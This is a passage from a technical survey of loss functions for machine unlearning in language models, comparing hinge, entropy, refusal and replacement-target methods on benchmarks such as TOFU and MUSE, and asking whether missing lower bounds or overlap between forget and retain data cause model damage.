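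A margin on probabilities hardly distinguishes rare tokens from very rare ones. Cutting an unwanted token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 changes the difference between it and the preferred token's probability by about 0.01, but lowers its log-probability by 4.6. A developer worried about an attacker who draws thousands of samples therefore needs a margin on the ratio of the two probabilities.

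The two margins also have different effects on open-ended questions. Suppose a model assigns a probability of about 1% to each of a hundred names as completions of "Her first name is". A log-probability margin of one requires the unwanted name to fall to about 0.4%, and no other name has to become much more likely. A probability margin of 0.1 requires some other name to exceed 10%, even though the context gives no reason to prefer it. The hinge that Patil and colleagues used is stricter still, because it reaches zero only if k tokens each have a probability of at least m, which is impossible when m is larger than 1/k.

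The log-probability hinge also has drawbacks. It pushes just as hard on a token that trails by slightly less than the margin as on one that the model has memorised, then switches off abruptly. Near the boundary, a large step can overshoot, as in the example, where the margin ended at −1.29 instead of −1. Updates for other texts can also push a token back across the boundary and reactivate the loss. Replacing the hinge with a softplus function, log(1 + eᵗ), smooths the corner, but then the gradient never reaches zero.

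### Flattening the whole distribution

Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, use a logit margin for a different purpose. They want the model to be equally uncertain about every token in the vocabulary at each position of a forget text. Their loss is the squared gap between the largest logit and the average logit:

( maxₖ zₖ − (1/V) Σₖ zₖ )²

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The loss is zero only when all the logits are equal. It never refers to the unwanted token. If "historical" is on top, training pushes "historical" down, and if "romance" then takes the lead, training pushes that down too. A hinge would have raised "romance" and stopped.

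If the gap is D, the gradient on the top logit is 2D(1 − 1/V), and on every other logit it is −2D/V. Entesari and colleagues call this gradient non-vanishing, although it shrinks in proportion to the gap and reaches zero at the minimum. It is still far larger than the gradient of the usual alternative, which maximises entropy by training towards a uniform distribution. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and one logit one unit above the rest, the gradient on that logit is about 2 for the flattening loss and about 0.00005 for the entropy loss.

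The gap also limits how confident the model can be. Entesari and colleagues prove that if the gap is at most δ, no token's probability exceeds

1 / ( 1 + (V − 1) exp(−Vδ/(V − 1)) )

For the same vocabulary and δ = 5, this is about 0.5%. The minimum of the loss is easy to describe but an odd target for unlearning. The retrained reference would predict a genre after "Her genre is", whereas a flat distribution gives punctuation marks and fragments of other languages the same probability as "historical".

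To protect other abilities, Entesari and colleagues set a limit on the retain loss instead of a fixed weight. They minimise the forget loss subject to

L_r ≤ (1 + a) × the original model's L_r

where L_r is the ordinary loss on the retain set and a is the degradation that the developer will accept. The algorithm first trains with a fixed weight λ on the retain loss. It then alternates between a step on the model weights and an update of λ:

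λ ← max( 0, λ + s (L_r − limit) )

Here s is a step size. The weight rises when the retain loss is over the limit and falls when it is under, so training doesn't keep improving predictions that are already good enough. The theory assumes that the losses are convex functions of the model's outputs and that the model can represent any outputs, so it holds only approximately for a real network. The limit applies to the average over the retain set, so some retained texts may get much worse.

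On TOFU, where the task was to forget 10% of the authors, the method had the highest "forget success" on all four models. This score combines low probability of the forgotten answers, low overlap with them, and the truth ratio. On Llama-3.1-8B, utility was 0.73, compared with 0.63 before unlearning and 0.65 for NPO. But forget success was 0.96, while the retrained reference scored only 0.69 and NPO scored 0.74. If the goal is to match the reference, NPO did better, and the flattening loss suppressed the forgotten answers far too much.

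The strange target also made the model's writing less fluent. A language model judge rated the 8B model's answers 7.7 out of 10 for fluency, compared with 9.8 for the retrained reference. Entesari and colleagues attribute the lower score to incoherent answers about the authors the model was trained to forget, and report that fluency on other questions was unaffected.

The MUSE News results don't support the published abstract's claim that the method consistently matches or exceeds the best baselines. On Llama-2-7B, the method lowered the score for retained knowledge from 0.56 to 0.40, while gradient difference kept it at 0.48 and NPO at 0.46, though both removed less of the news content. On the 13-billion-parameter version, gradient difference did slightly better on both retention and forgetting. All the baselines used a retain weight of one, and Entesari and colleagues lacked the resources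 to tune any method extensively. SimNPO, which came first in *OpenUnlearning*'s tuned comparison, barely forgot anything here on the two smallest models, so the flattening loss's lead on TOFU would probably be smaller against better-tuned baselines.

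## The case for training towards a specified replacement

A hinge loss sets how far an unwanted token's probability must fall, but like gradient ascent and the unlikelihood loss, it doesn't specify which words should take the token's place. Some researchers consider this the underlying problem and think a lower bound or a fading gradient would address only its effects. A model has to write something after "Her genre is", and if the developer doesn't choose a distribution for that position, the side effects of training will determine it. These researchers therefore treat suppression as ordinary training towards a target the model can reach.

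### Removing one token and keeping the rest

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed targeted negative training, base their argument on which models minimize the loss. Negative likelihood and unlikelihood both approach their lowest values as the unwanted token's probability approaches zero, whether the model puts the rest of its probability on one other token or spreads it over thousands. Adding ordinary training on the acceptable tokens doesn't determine how to distribute that probability, because those tokens are at other positions in the text.

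Their target sets the unwanted token u to zero and scales up the rest of the original distribution p₀:

p*(i) = p₀(i) / (1 − p₀(u)) for every other token i

In the three-token example, the alternatives start at 0.06 and 0.04, so the target is 0.6 and 0.4. Of all the distributions that never produce u, this one is closest to the original in KL divergence. Any such distribution q satisfies

KL(q ‖ p₀) = KL(q ‖ p*) − log(1 − p₀(u))

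and since the last term doesn't depend on q, the minimum is at q = p*.

Training lowers the divergence from p* wherever an annotator has marked a token as unwanted, and the divergence from p₀ everywhere else. With KL(p* ‖ p), the gradient on each logit is pᵢ − p*(i). At the start of the example, the gradients are 0.90, −0.54 and −0.36, the same as those of the unlikelihood loss. They then diverge, because unlikelihood keeps raising the logit of the more probable alternative faster, while training towards p* keeps the alternatives near their original ratio of three to two. The table shows the example after 100 steps with a step size of one.

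| Loss | Unwanted | Runner-up | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | practically 0 | practically 1 | practically 0 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.006 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Inverted hinge | 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.003 |
| Targeted negative training | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two versions of a 220-million-parameter T5 model. One summarised news articles and, by an automatic check, invented details in 21% of its summaries. The other replied to online comments, and 8% of its replies contained toxic language. They compared settings that removed at least three quarters of the unwanted text, and used BLEU, a word-overlap score out of 100, to measure how closely the new outputs resembled the old ones. On the comments, the best variant scored 61, compared with 37 for unlikelihood and 14 for negative likelihood. On the summaries, the variant they report scored 49 and unlikelihood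 scored 50, but the variant produced far fewer stray "??" marks (67 compared with 324). With a larger model, the one-billion-parameter PaLM 2, they struggled to remove more than half of the invented details using the method. The older losses removed more but introduced many more obvious errors.

Renormalising also raises the probability of any other bad words that nobody marked. If "romance" were false too, the target would raise its probability from 0.06 to 0.6. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but reply that a developer can mark more tokens later, in any order, and reach the same target. For unlearning, a target probability of zero is also too low, because the retrained reference would still sometimes produce "historical".

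### Lowering one logit by a fixed amount

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, use a target that can leave the unwanted token some probability. They take the original model's logits, subtract a constant γ from the unwanted token's logit, apply the softmax and train the model to match the result, which stays fixed throughout training. With γ = 3, the three-token example should end at 0.31, 0.41 and 0.28. The answer margin falls by exactly γ, from 2.71 to −0.29, so γ sets the amount of suppression much as the margin does in a hinge loss. Unlike a hinge loss, the target keeps all the other tokens in their original proportions relative to one another. As γ grows, the target approaches that of targeted negative training.

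On passages that a small GPT-Neo model had memorised, UNDIAL cut a measure of extractable text from 0.20 to 0.02. MAUVE, a score for the quality of generated text, fell from 0.72 to 0.45. NPO removed slightly less of the memorised text and left MAUVE at 0.03. However, UNDIAL raised the perplexity of the model's writing from 17 to 66. Raising γ from 10 to 30 changed little, as one would expect, because at γ = 10 the target already gives a memorised token almost no probability.

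On MUSE News, Dong and colleagues applied several unlearning requests in sequence without any retain data. Utility stayed above 0.4 with their method but fell close to zero with gradient ascent and NPO, even when those used a retain loss. However, they took the scores for gradient ascent and NPO from the original MUSE experiments. In their own runs they trained only small add-on matrices (LoRA), which may explain some of the stability.

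### Training the model to answer "I don't know"

Both of these targets leave the model guessing at an answer. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, object to guessing, even when the retrained reference model guesses too. They had GPT-4o judge the TOFU reference model's answers about the forgotten authors, and it labeled 74% of them hallucinations. If the authors were real people, a model that matched the reference perfectly would spread false claims about them. A refusal avoids this, and users can understand a refusal.

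The simplest version minimises −log p(refusal | x_f), where x_f is a question from the forget set and the refusal comes from a list of 100 phrases such as "I don't know". This is the ordinary prediction loss, so training settles as the refusal becomes likely. But the loss doesn't directly lower the probability of the old answer, and Yuan and colleagues found that this probability hardly changed. The loss mainly changes how an answer begins, so a user who supplies the first few words of the old answer may still get the rest.

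The bigger problem is that the refusals spread. Questions about forgotten and retained authors look alike, so a model that learns to refuse the first kind starts refusing the second. An ordinary retain loss raises the probability of the right answer but doesn't specifically push the refusal down. Yuan and colleagues therefore add an "answer preservation" loss on retained questions:

−(1/β) log σ( β log [ p(right answer) / p(refusal) ] )

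This is a preference loss without a reference model. Its gradient is small while the right answer is far more likely than the refusal, and grows if the gap in likelihood narrows.

Answer preservation was tested by making Llama-3-8B forget 20 real people. Utility, again a harmonic mean, was measured on questions about other people. It was 0.61 before unlearning, and fell to zero with refusals and an ordinary retain loss, but only to 0.53 with answer preservation. Even with answer preservation, accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 51% to 34%.

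### A gentler path to the same refusal

Two losses can share a target and still damage the model to different degrees. *Unlearning That Lasts* traces part of the damage to the first few training steps. At the start, the model gives the refusal almost no probability, so the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss is close to its maximum. A retain loss that compares the model with its original version has no gradient to counteract it, because the two are still identical.

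The paper's method, JensUn, replaces the prediction loss with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If M is the average of two distributions P and Q, the divergence is

½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

and it always lies between zero and log 2. P is the model's prediction, and Q puts all its probability on the next token of "No idea", repeated to the length of the old answer. Let q be the probability that the model gives this token. Adding up the sizes of the gradients on all the logits gives

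prediction loss: 2(1 − q)

Jensen-Shannon divergence: q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q)

These are 2.0 and 0.007 when q is 0.001, and 1.0 and 0.27 when q is 0.5. JensUn thus starts slowly by design, although Klochkov considered gradient ascent's slow start a defect. JensUn also uses the divergence as its retain loss to keep predictions on retained text close to the original model's.

The test set consisted of 100 questions about obscure historical events, and a fact counted as remembered if Llama-3.2-3B gave it in reply to any of several rephrasings. A version that used KL divergence towards a fixed string reduced recall from 76% to 1%, and JensUn reduced it to zero. The two differed more in the quality of their general replies. In pairwise comparisons with the original model, where 0.5 means equal quality, the KL version scored 0.36 and JensUn scored 0.48. So a well-defined target doesn't by itself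 preserve general quality, which also depends on the loss used to train towards it.

JensUn also refused less broadly than the models in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. Only 4.2% of its 4,000 answers to related questions were refusals or garbled text. Results were mixed on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. Plain refusal training lowered recall on direct questions only from 79% to 75%. JensUn lowered it to 6%, but also lowered accuracy on questions the model should still answer from 61% to 42%.

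### Training towards uncertainty

A developer can also train the model to be uncertain about every token. Yuan and colleagues reason that a randomly initialised model contains no information about the forget set and predicts all tokens about equally. They therefore minimise the KL divergence from the model's prediction to a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, which equals log V − H(p), where V is the vocabulary size and H(p) is the entropy of the prediction. On the 20 real people, this loss left utility at 0.49 and NPO left it at 0.21 when each was combined with the same ordinary retain loss. The logit-margin loss of Entesari and colleagues also pushes the model's prediction towards a uniform distribution.

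Complete uniformity is more than most developers need, and the loss keeps pushing until the model reaches it. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, stop earlier with a clamped version, averaged over the N tokens of a forget text:

(1/N) Σ max( 0, t log V − H(p) )

The threshold t is a fraction between zero and one. The loss applies a hinge to entropy: it lies between 0 and t log V, and a token's gradient is exactly zero once the entropy of the prediction reaches t log V. With the paper's setting of t = 0.7 and a vocabulary of V = 32,000 tokens, this happens when the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 1,400 tokens.

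The loss has no term for the unwanted token, so its guarantee is weaker than it looks. If the rest of the probability were spread evenly, the gradient could reach zero while the unwanted token still had a probability of 0.36 and was the model's first choice. In practice, its probability fell much further. After BLADE unlearned 10% of the TOFU authors in Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones was 0.04, compared with 0.38 for the retrained reference. This low overlap counts as a success in the composite score that Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report, where BLADE scores 0.80 and the reference scores 0.68.

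BLADE combines the loss with other protections. It trains only LoRA matrices, takes three repair steps on retained text before every forgetting step, and raises the weight on the retain loss quickly whenever that loss exceeds a limit, then lowers it slowly. On MUSE Books, removing the clamp cut the composite score from 0.82 to 0.78. Training all the weights instead of the LoRA matrices cut it to 0.46, and removing the limit on the retain loss cut it to 0.23. Each version was run only once, but the results suggest that the clamp contributes much less than the other protections.

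### Learning the unwanted text and subtracting it

All these targets are guesses at what the retrained reference would predict. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because measuring the right target requires a model that has already forgotten. To get around this, they train a small assistant model to do the opposite of unlearning. The assistant learns the forget set by ordinary training and learns to predict a uniform distribution on retained text. Both parts of its loss have a lower bound, so training doesn't have to maximise anything.

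When the system generates text, it subtracts a multiple α of the assistant's logits from the original model's:

z_new = z_original − α z_assistant

Suppose the assistant gives the unwanted token in the three-token example a logit 4 above the other two, which have equal logits. With α = 0.75, the value used for TOFU, the subtraction lowers the unwanted token's logit by 3 relative to the others and gives probabilities of 0.31, 0.41 and 0.28. UNDIAL with γ = 3 gives the same result, but here the size of the reduction at each position depends on the assistant's logits. On other topics, those logits should be nearly equal, so the subtraction should have little effect, because subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

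The assistant consists of the first eight layers of the original model with about 20 million new trainable parameters, so training took less than a third as long as with NPO. On the task of forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors, forget quality was 0.52 and utility stayed at 0.62, its value before unlearning. NPO with a retain loss had a forget quality of 0.29 and a utility of 0.53. Ji and colleagues gave every baseline a retain weight of one, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

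The method depends heavily on extra data. GPT-3.5 paraphrased the answers to be forgotten and wrote false versions that the assistant model was trained not to favour. With neither kind of text, forget quality was 10⁻⁷. The assistant model also has to run alongside the original model for every token, which slows generation unless the two run in parallel.

For a deletion request, a more serious objection is that the original weights still contain the data to be deleted, and anyone who obtains them can run them without the subtraction. Dong and colleagues add that an assistant of this kind holds exactly the data the developer wanted to forget, so a leak would be worse than before. The method suits a company that keeps its model behind an interface better than one that releases the weights.

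### Choosing a replacement that doesn't stand out

This approach requires choosing a replacement, and no choice suits every request. Ji and colleagues criticise uniform targets for erasing ordinary knowledge of language along with the facts. On TOFU, training towards a uniform distribution with a retain loss cut the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on retained questions from 98% to 63%. They found that UNDIAL's target did better, at 78%, but was sensitive to the size of the offset.

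Advocates of specifying the replacement can reply that every suppressing loss leads to some replacement, and that a developer can at least inspect one chosen in advance. The exact wording may also matter less than critics fear, since forgetting with JensUn was just as complete when the target string was "Don't know that" instead of "No idea".

A conspicuous replacement can reveal what the developer removed, just as excessive suppression can. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) calls this the Streisand effect. *Boundary Unlearning* (2023) found that training classifiers towards random labels made their predictions on the forgotten data far more uncertain than a retrained model's, which could expose the whole forget set.

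TOFU gives similar evidence for language models. Its forget-quality test distinguished the uniform-target model from the retrained reference with a p-value of around 10⁻²¹, even lower than for the model that had forgotten nothing. Refusing questions about the forgotten authors could be just as conspicuous if the model answers freely about every other author.

BLADE's scores on a test for guessing whether a text was in the training data were also on the side that normally indicates too much suppression. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues reply that the scores must reflect clean forgetting because the model kept its other abilities. That doesn't answer the concern, because a model can keep its other abilities and still behave oddly on the texts it was trained to forget.

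A better reply is that the same leak can occur when the outputs aren't uniform. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020), which predates this work on language models, describes an attacker who queries a model before and after unlearning and compares the outputs. The attacker could identify the removed example with an AUC of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A less conspicuous replacement helps against someone who sees only the final model, but it can't hide the change from someone who also has the old one.

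## Is the missing lower bound what damages the model?

Supporters of fading and hinge losses argue that gradient ascent damages models because it never stops pushing against unwanted tokens. A rival explanation is that the forget and retain texts depend on many of the same weights, so a strong push against the forget text changes predictions on the retain text, whatever the shape of the loss. A developer should replace the loss if the first explanation is right. If the second is right, a new loss will help only by reducing the total push, and the choice of retain data matters more.

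### Swapping only the forget term

In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, Cha, Cho and colleagues compared gradient difference with a version that keeps its retain loss but uses the inverted hinge loss as the forget term. They used GPT-Neo models of three sizes, trained on a large text collection called the Pile. Each forget set was 32 passages of 200 tokens that an outsider can easily extract from such a model, and the retain set was Wikipedia text. They stopped each run when the model met Jang and colleagues' stopping rule, or after 20 passes if it hadn't.

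The table gives perplexity on held-out Pile text, averaged over five forget sets. The low-rank columns come from runs that trained only rank-16 LoRA matrices, about 1% of the parameters. Every method except gradient ascent includes the retain loss.

| Parameters | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | Inverted hinge | Gradient difference, low-rank | Inverted hinge, low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
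| 125 million | 17.8 | 577.8 | 54.2 | 18.1 | 129.4 | 32.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.5 | 15.8 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 31.8 | 14.9 |
| 2.7 billion | 10.4 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 10.7 | 61.1 | 22.2 |

With full fine-tuning, the hinge prevented nearly all the damage on the smallest and largest models. The middle-sized model had no damage to prevent, since gradient difference slightly lowered its perplexity. On the smallest model, the hinge did far less harm than gradient difference even though it needed 17.2 passes on average and gradient difference only 4.6, so the number of updates doesn't explain the difference. The harm was mostly to open-ended writing. On the smallest model, the dialogue score fell from 9.4 to 5.9 with gradient difference and rose to 10.3 with the hinge, while accuracy on nine classification tasks was almost the same for both.

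The retain text also mattered. On the smallest model, adding it to gradient ascent cut perplexity from 578 to 54, and switching to the hinge loss then cut perplexity to 18. No run used the hinge loss without retain text, so the experiment can't show how much the hinge would achieve alone.

In the low-rank runs, the hinge still did less damage than gradient difference, but it roughly doubled perplexity on the smallest and largest models, so a loss with a lower bound can evidently do harm too. The hinge was also slow. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it used all 20 passes, and the model still correctly predicted 45% of the tokens it was meant to forget, compared with about 30% in the runs that met the target.

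Cha and colleagues sped up the low-rank runs by starting the LoRA matrices from the weights that mattered most for the forget set and least for the retain set. With the hinge loss, perplexity then fell to between 14.7 and 24.0. With gradient difference, it rose from 31.8 to 54.5 and from 61.1 to 68.7 on the two larger models, but fell on the smallest. This is some of the better evidence that the damage comes from lowering the likelihood without limit, because the same speedup helped the bounded hinge loss on all three models but hurt the unbounded gradient difference on two.

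Still, the swap doesn't isolate the effect of the lower bound. The inverted hinge loss also has small gradients on tokens the model is nearly certain of, and it shifts the freed probability towards the most likely alternative. Any of these three changes could have protected the model. Every loss also used the same learning rate of 0.0002, which may suit some losses better than others.

### A bounded loss that did badly

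The same researchers tested a larger set of losses on TOFU, again with LoRA. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B after five passes of training to forget 10% of the authors. All three methods include a retain loss. "Probability" is the length-adjusted probability of the forgotten answers, which was 0.99 before unlearning and 0.15 in the retrained reference. Utility was 0.63 for both models.

| LoRA rank | Gradient difference: probability | Utility | Inverted hinge: probability | Utility | NPO: probability | Utility |
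|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 32 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

The hinge's high utility in the upper rows means little, because the model had barely forgotten anything. But at rank 32 the hinge had suppressed the answers slightly further than the reference, with no loss of utility. It also did better when runs that forgot similar amounts are compared. Gradient difference at rank 8 and the hinge at rank 16 both left the probability near 0.5, but utility was 0.56 with gradient difference and 0.65 with the hinge. The hinge still did not make the model closely resemble the reference, since forget quality at rank 32 was only about 10⁻⁸.

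The NPO columns fit the first explanation less well. NPO's loss can't fall below zero, yet utility was below 0.5 at every rank, even where the forgotten answers were still more likely than in the reference model. If the missing bound were the main cause of the damage, NPO should have done about as well as the hinge. But NPO starts out much like gradient ascent, so its early steps may have done the harm, as Fan and colleagues argued when they proposed SimNPO.

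### Newer comparisons

These 2024 experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters. Garg and colleagues later tried the inverted hinge loss on Llama-3.1-70B with the same 10% forget set. Utility was between 0.61 and 0.65, but forget quality never exceeded about 10⁻¹³. Adding the special starting point for the LoRA matrices raised forget quality to as much as 0.007 and lowered utility to between 0.55 and 0.60. So the hinge loss again preserved utility mainly when the model forgot little.

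Their own method keeps the unbounded loss but limits the weights by passing the LoRA weight changes through a sine function, which has a fixed range. With ordinary LoRA, gradient difference made the logits drift erratically, and higher ranks were less stable. With the sine function, the drift stayed near zero at every rank. This supports the idea that unlimited movement does harm, but also means a developer can prevent that movement without giving the loss a lower bound.

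In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.2-1B for ten passes on TOFU, with three random seeds per method. They used KL divergence to measure how far the final models' predictions were from those of the retrained reference.

| Forget set | Method | Divergence on forgotten answers | Divergence on retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of authors | Gradient difference | 3.49 | 0.69 |
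| 1% of authors | NPO | 1.69 | 0.14 |
| 5% of authors | Gradient difference | 5.32 | 1.18 |
| 5% of authors | NPO | 1.37 | 0.78 |
| 5% of authors | SimNPO | 2.29 | 0.065 |

Gradient difference did the most damage to retained answers in both tasks, as the first explanation predicts. But on the larger forget set, the two bounded losses differed by a factor of twelve, while NPO and gradient difference differed by a factor of only 1.5. The methods also ended at different levels of forgetting, so the table mixes the effect of the loss with that of the amount of suppression.

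Klochkov's baselines avoid that problem because he stopped training at the same level of recall for every loss. Under that rule, gradient ascent preserved as much knowledge as NPO and unlikelihood. EvoMU's search and the tests of BLADE's separate parts also suggest that the bound matters less than the tuning and the retain loss. The bound seems to matter little when the retain data are good and training ends soon after the model forgets the text.

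### A minimum in the wrong place

The overlap explanation has its clearest support in models simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose a model predicts a single number w for every input. Nine retained examples have the label 1, and one forget example has the label 0. Ordinary training on all ten with squared error gives the average, 0.9. Retraining without the forget example gives 1. Gradient difference with a forget weight of ρ minimises

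9(w − 1)² − ρw²

This has a minimum at w = 9/(9 − ρ) as long as ρ is below nine. The minimum is at 1.125 when ρ = 1 and at 9 when ρ = 8. Training converges in both cases, but to a prediction that is wrong for the forget example and for all nine retained ones. Only ρ = 0, which means no ascent, gives the retrained model.

Zhao and colleagues derive the general version for linear regression with weight decay. Let n be the number of training examples and e the retrained model's errors on the forget examples. The difference between the two models' outputs on any set of inputs a is

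(ρ/n) K_af (I − (ρ/n) K_ff)⁻¹ e

The paper calls K_ff and K_af leverage matrices. The formula holds, and the loss has a minimum, when ρ/n times the largest eigenvalue of K_ff is less than one. In the example, K_ff/n is 1/9, so the threshold for ρ is nine.

K_ff, the forget self-leverage, measures how little the retained data limits changes to the model's outputs on the forget examples. It is large for an example with unusual features. Even a small forget weight then removes the minimum, and the outputs change greatly at weights below that. Setting a to the retained inputs gives K_rf, the retain cross-leverage, which measures how much a change aimed at the forget examples alters the outputs on retained ones. It is large when the two sets use the same features in similar ways. A single measure of similarity would mix up the instability caused by unusual forget examples with the damage to retained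 outputs caused by familiar ones.

The exact threshold is specific to squared error, but the reason for the wrong minimum is more general. The gradient of the retain loss is zero at the retrained model, so any forget loss with a nonzero gradient there moves the model away from it. This applies to gradient ascent and also to NPO and unlikelihood, although the gradients of the last two may be small. A hinge loss avoids this if the retrained model already meets the margin, because its gradient is then zero.

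### When forgetting goes backwards

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that the combined loss can even move a model in the opposite direction from retraining. They study logistic regression with the exponential loss, a standard substitute that is easier to solve. If a useful feature appears in 450 of 900 retained examples and 45 of 100 forget examples, and weight decay is 0.01, their formulas give the feature a weight of 2.853 in the original model and 2.861 in the retrained one. The weight should rise slightly because the feature is more common among the retained examples (50%) than among the forget examples (45%).

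Gradient difference averages the loss over each set separately and subtracts, so the 45% cancels most of the 50%. What remains is

0.05 exp(−w) + 0.005 w²

This loss has a single minimum, at w = 1.33. The developer would have done better not to fine-tune the model. If the feature were more common in the forget set than in the retain set, the loss would have no minimum.

In a second example, every loss term has a lower bound, because the loss uses squared error and the model's outputs lie between zero and one. The model has two parameters. The training set has five negative points in one place, four positive points in a second, one negative point in a third and four positive points in a fourth. The original model classifies every point correctly except the lone negative one. The task is then to forget two of the four positive points in the fourth place. Retraining without them keeps the same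 decision boundary and classifies 11 of the remaining 12 points correctly. In gradient difference, the two forgotten points cancel the two identical ones that remain, which has the same effect as removing all four. The boundary moves to fix the lone negative point, and the model gets both remaining points in the fourth place wrong. Further training on the retained data may not help, because the model is now in a different local minimum. Changing the forget weight would fix this case, but a similar one can be built for any weight.

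Overlap can therefore cause damage even when training doesn't push the loss down indefinitely, but it is less clear how often this happens in language models. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues start with randomly chosen forget sets, for which the retrained model should be as accurate on the forgotten examples as on new test examples. With 1,000 forget examples, the chance of a gap above five percentage points is at most 1.4% under their bound. Image classifiers are usually right about new images, so making one fail on the forgotten images moves it away from the retrained model. But a language model can't guess the birthplace of an invented author it has never read about. In the TOFU runs above, the retrained model gave the forgotten answers a far lower probability than the original model did, so suppression at least starts in the right direction.

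The scope of the negative result is also disputed. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) combines forget-set gradients with gradients computed at the original model, and proves that this method outperforms retraining from scratch for some forget-set sizes. Overlap therefore doesn't make forget-set gradients useless, though simply subtracting the two losses may use them poorly.

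### Overlap in trained networks

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested gradient ascent on small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, comparing the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings, with or without training on retained images, either changed almost nothing or broke the model. No setting showed any sign of unlearning the hardest forget set, which contained the images with the most influence on the model's predictions. On another influential set, some runs succeeded without breaking the model, but forgetting 0.2% of the data took about a quarter as much computation as full retraining. With only ten random images, some runs of plain gradient ascent looked successful, but finding them required choosing the learning rate and stopping point after seeing the results.

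Some data sets were harder for the model to forget than others, and the missing lower bound alone doesn't predict that difference. But these tests didn't include a bounded loss, so they can't show whether one would have failed on the same sets.

Zhao and colleagues did include bounded losses in their tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the lower bound made hardly any difference at equal forgetting. They tuned each method's forget weight so that its loss on 200 forgotten images matched the retrained model's. Test accuracy was then 90.4% for gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO, compared with 90.7% after retraining. Their KL divergences from the retrained model on the forgotten images were also close, at 0.057, 0.054 and 0.053 respectively.

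However, that result is easy to get on MNIST. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found that original and retrained models barely differ on the forgotten images, because so many digits are near-duplicates, and they warn that a method can appear to succeed there by doing very little.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a harder test, forgetting a whole digit. They used the leverage matrices to set the forget weight at 30% of the estimated threshold. Training was stable on all 330 forget sets they tried, and the models no longer recognised the forgotten digit. But the average weight was below 0.001, so nearly all the forgetting must have come from ordinary training on the other nine digits. NPO behaved much like gradient difference at these weights because its forget term had barely begun to fade. SimNPO stayed closest to the retrained model because its default settings had nearly switched off the forget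 term. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two methods' β values, each method behaved as the other had.

They also tested whether leverage predicts damage in a language model. Before unlearning Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, they scored each retained question by its approximate cross-leverage with the forget set. Across gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO, the rank correlation between this score and the eventual change, relative to the retrained model, ranged from 0.26 to 0.49. The quarter of questions with the highest scores changed 1.3 to 3.7 times as much as the quarter with the lowest. Overlap therefore helps predict which answers are damaged under both bounded and unbounded losses. But the scores were no better overall than scores that take less compute, such as the original model's loss on each question or the size of its gradient, and they didn't predict how large the damage would be.

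*Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) covers a case where the overlap is very strong. It tries to remove a small model's skill in geometry, number theory and probability while keeping its other mathematics. Gradient ascent cut the unwanted skill substantially, but accuracy on the other topics fell by more than ten percentage points. With a retain loss strong enough to protect those topics, the model forgot almost nothing, solving 44 of 150 problems in the unwanted topics, down from 45. A bounded forget loss would face the same conflict, because solving a geometry problem takes algebra, which the model is meant to keep.

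### Separating the two causes

The earlier formula for a linear output layer multiplies the push by the overlap between the two inputs, so damage requires both. An experiment should therefore vary the push and the overlap independently.

The cleanest way to vary the bound is to give gradient ascent a floor, by minimising

max( log p_u, log c )

for a small probability c. While the unwanted token's probability p_u is above c, the gradient is identical to that of gradient ascent. Below c it is zero. Unlike a switch to the inverted hinge loss or NPO, this changes nothing about the early steps or about which alternatives gain probability while the loss is active.

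To vary the overlap, a researcher could generate two groups of invented authors in the style of TOFU. One group would share genres, birthplaces and phrasing with the retained authors, and the other would have as little in common with them as possible. The researcher would need to tune the learning rate separately for each loss, and should compare the losses both at checkpoints where the forgotten answers have the same average probability and at the end of a long run.

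If the missing lower bound causes most of the damage, the versions with and without the bound should perform similarly until many tokens have fallen below c, and then only the version without it should deteriorate. If overlap between the unwanted and retained text causes most of the damage, retained answers about similar authors should get worse before any token reaches the bound, and adding the bound should not prevent this.

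## Do bounded losses stop too early?

A bounded loss may do little damage to the rest of the model simply because it suppresses the unwanted text too little. Yin and colleagues argue that this is usually what happens. In their account, a saturating loss stops suppressing the unwanted answer while the model still ranks it near the top, and a little further fine-tuning brings it back. They measured how far fourteen published methods suppress the answer before stopping, then designed an additional loss to suppress it further.

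### The margin cliff

Averaging the answer margin over every word of an answer would reveal little, because most words are easy. Even a model that never read about Carmen Montenegro expects "fiction" after "writes historical". Yin and colleagues therefore use one position per answer, the one where the model's prediction has the highest entropy, and average the margins there over the forget set. They then compare the result with the retrained reference:

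cliff gap = average margin of the unlearned model − average margin of the reference

A positive gap means that the unlearned model still favours the forgotten answers more than a model that never saw them.

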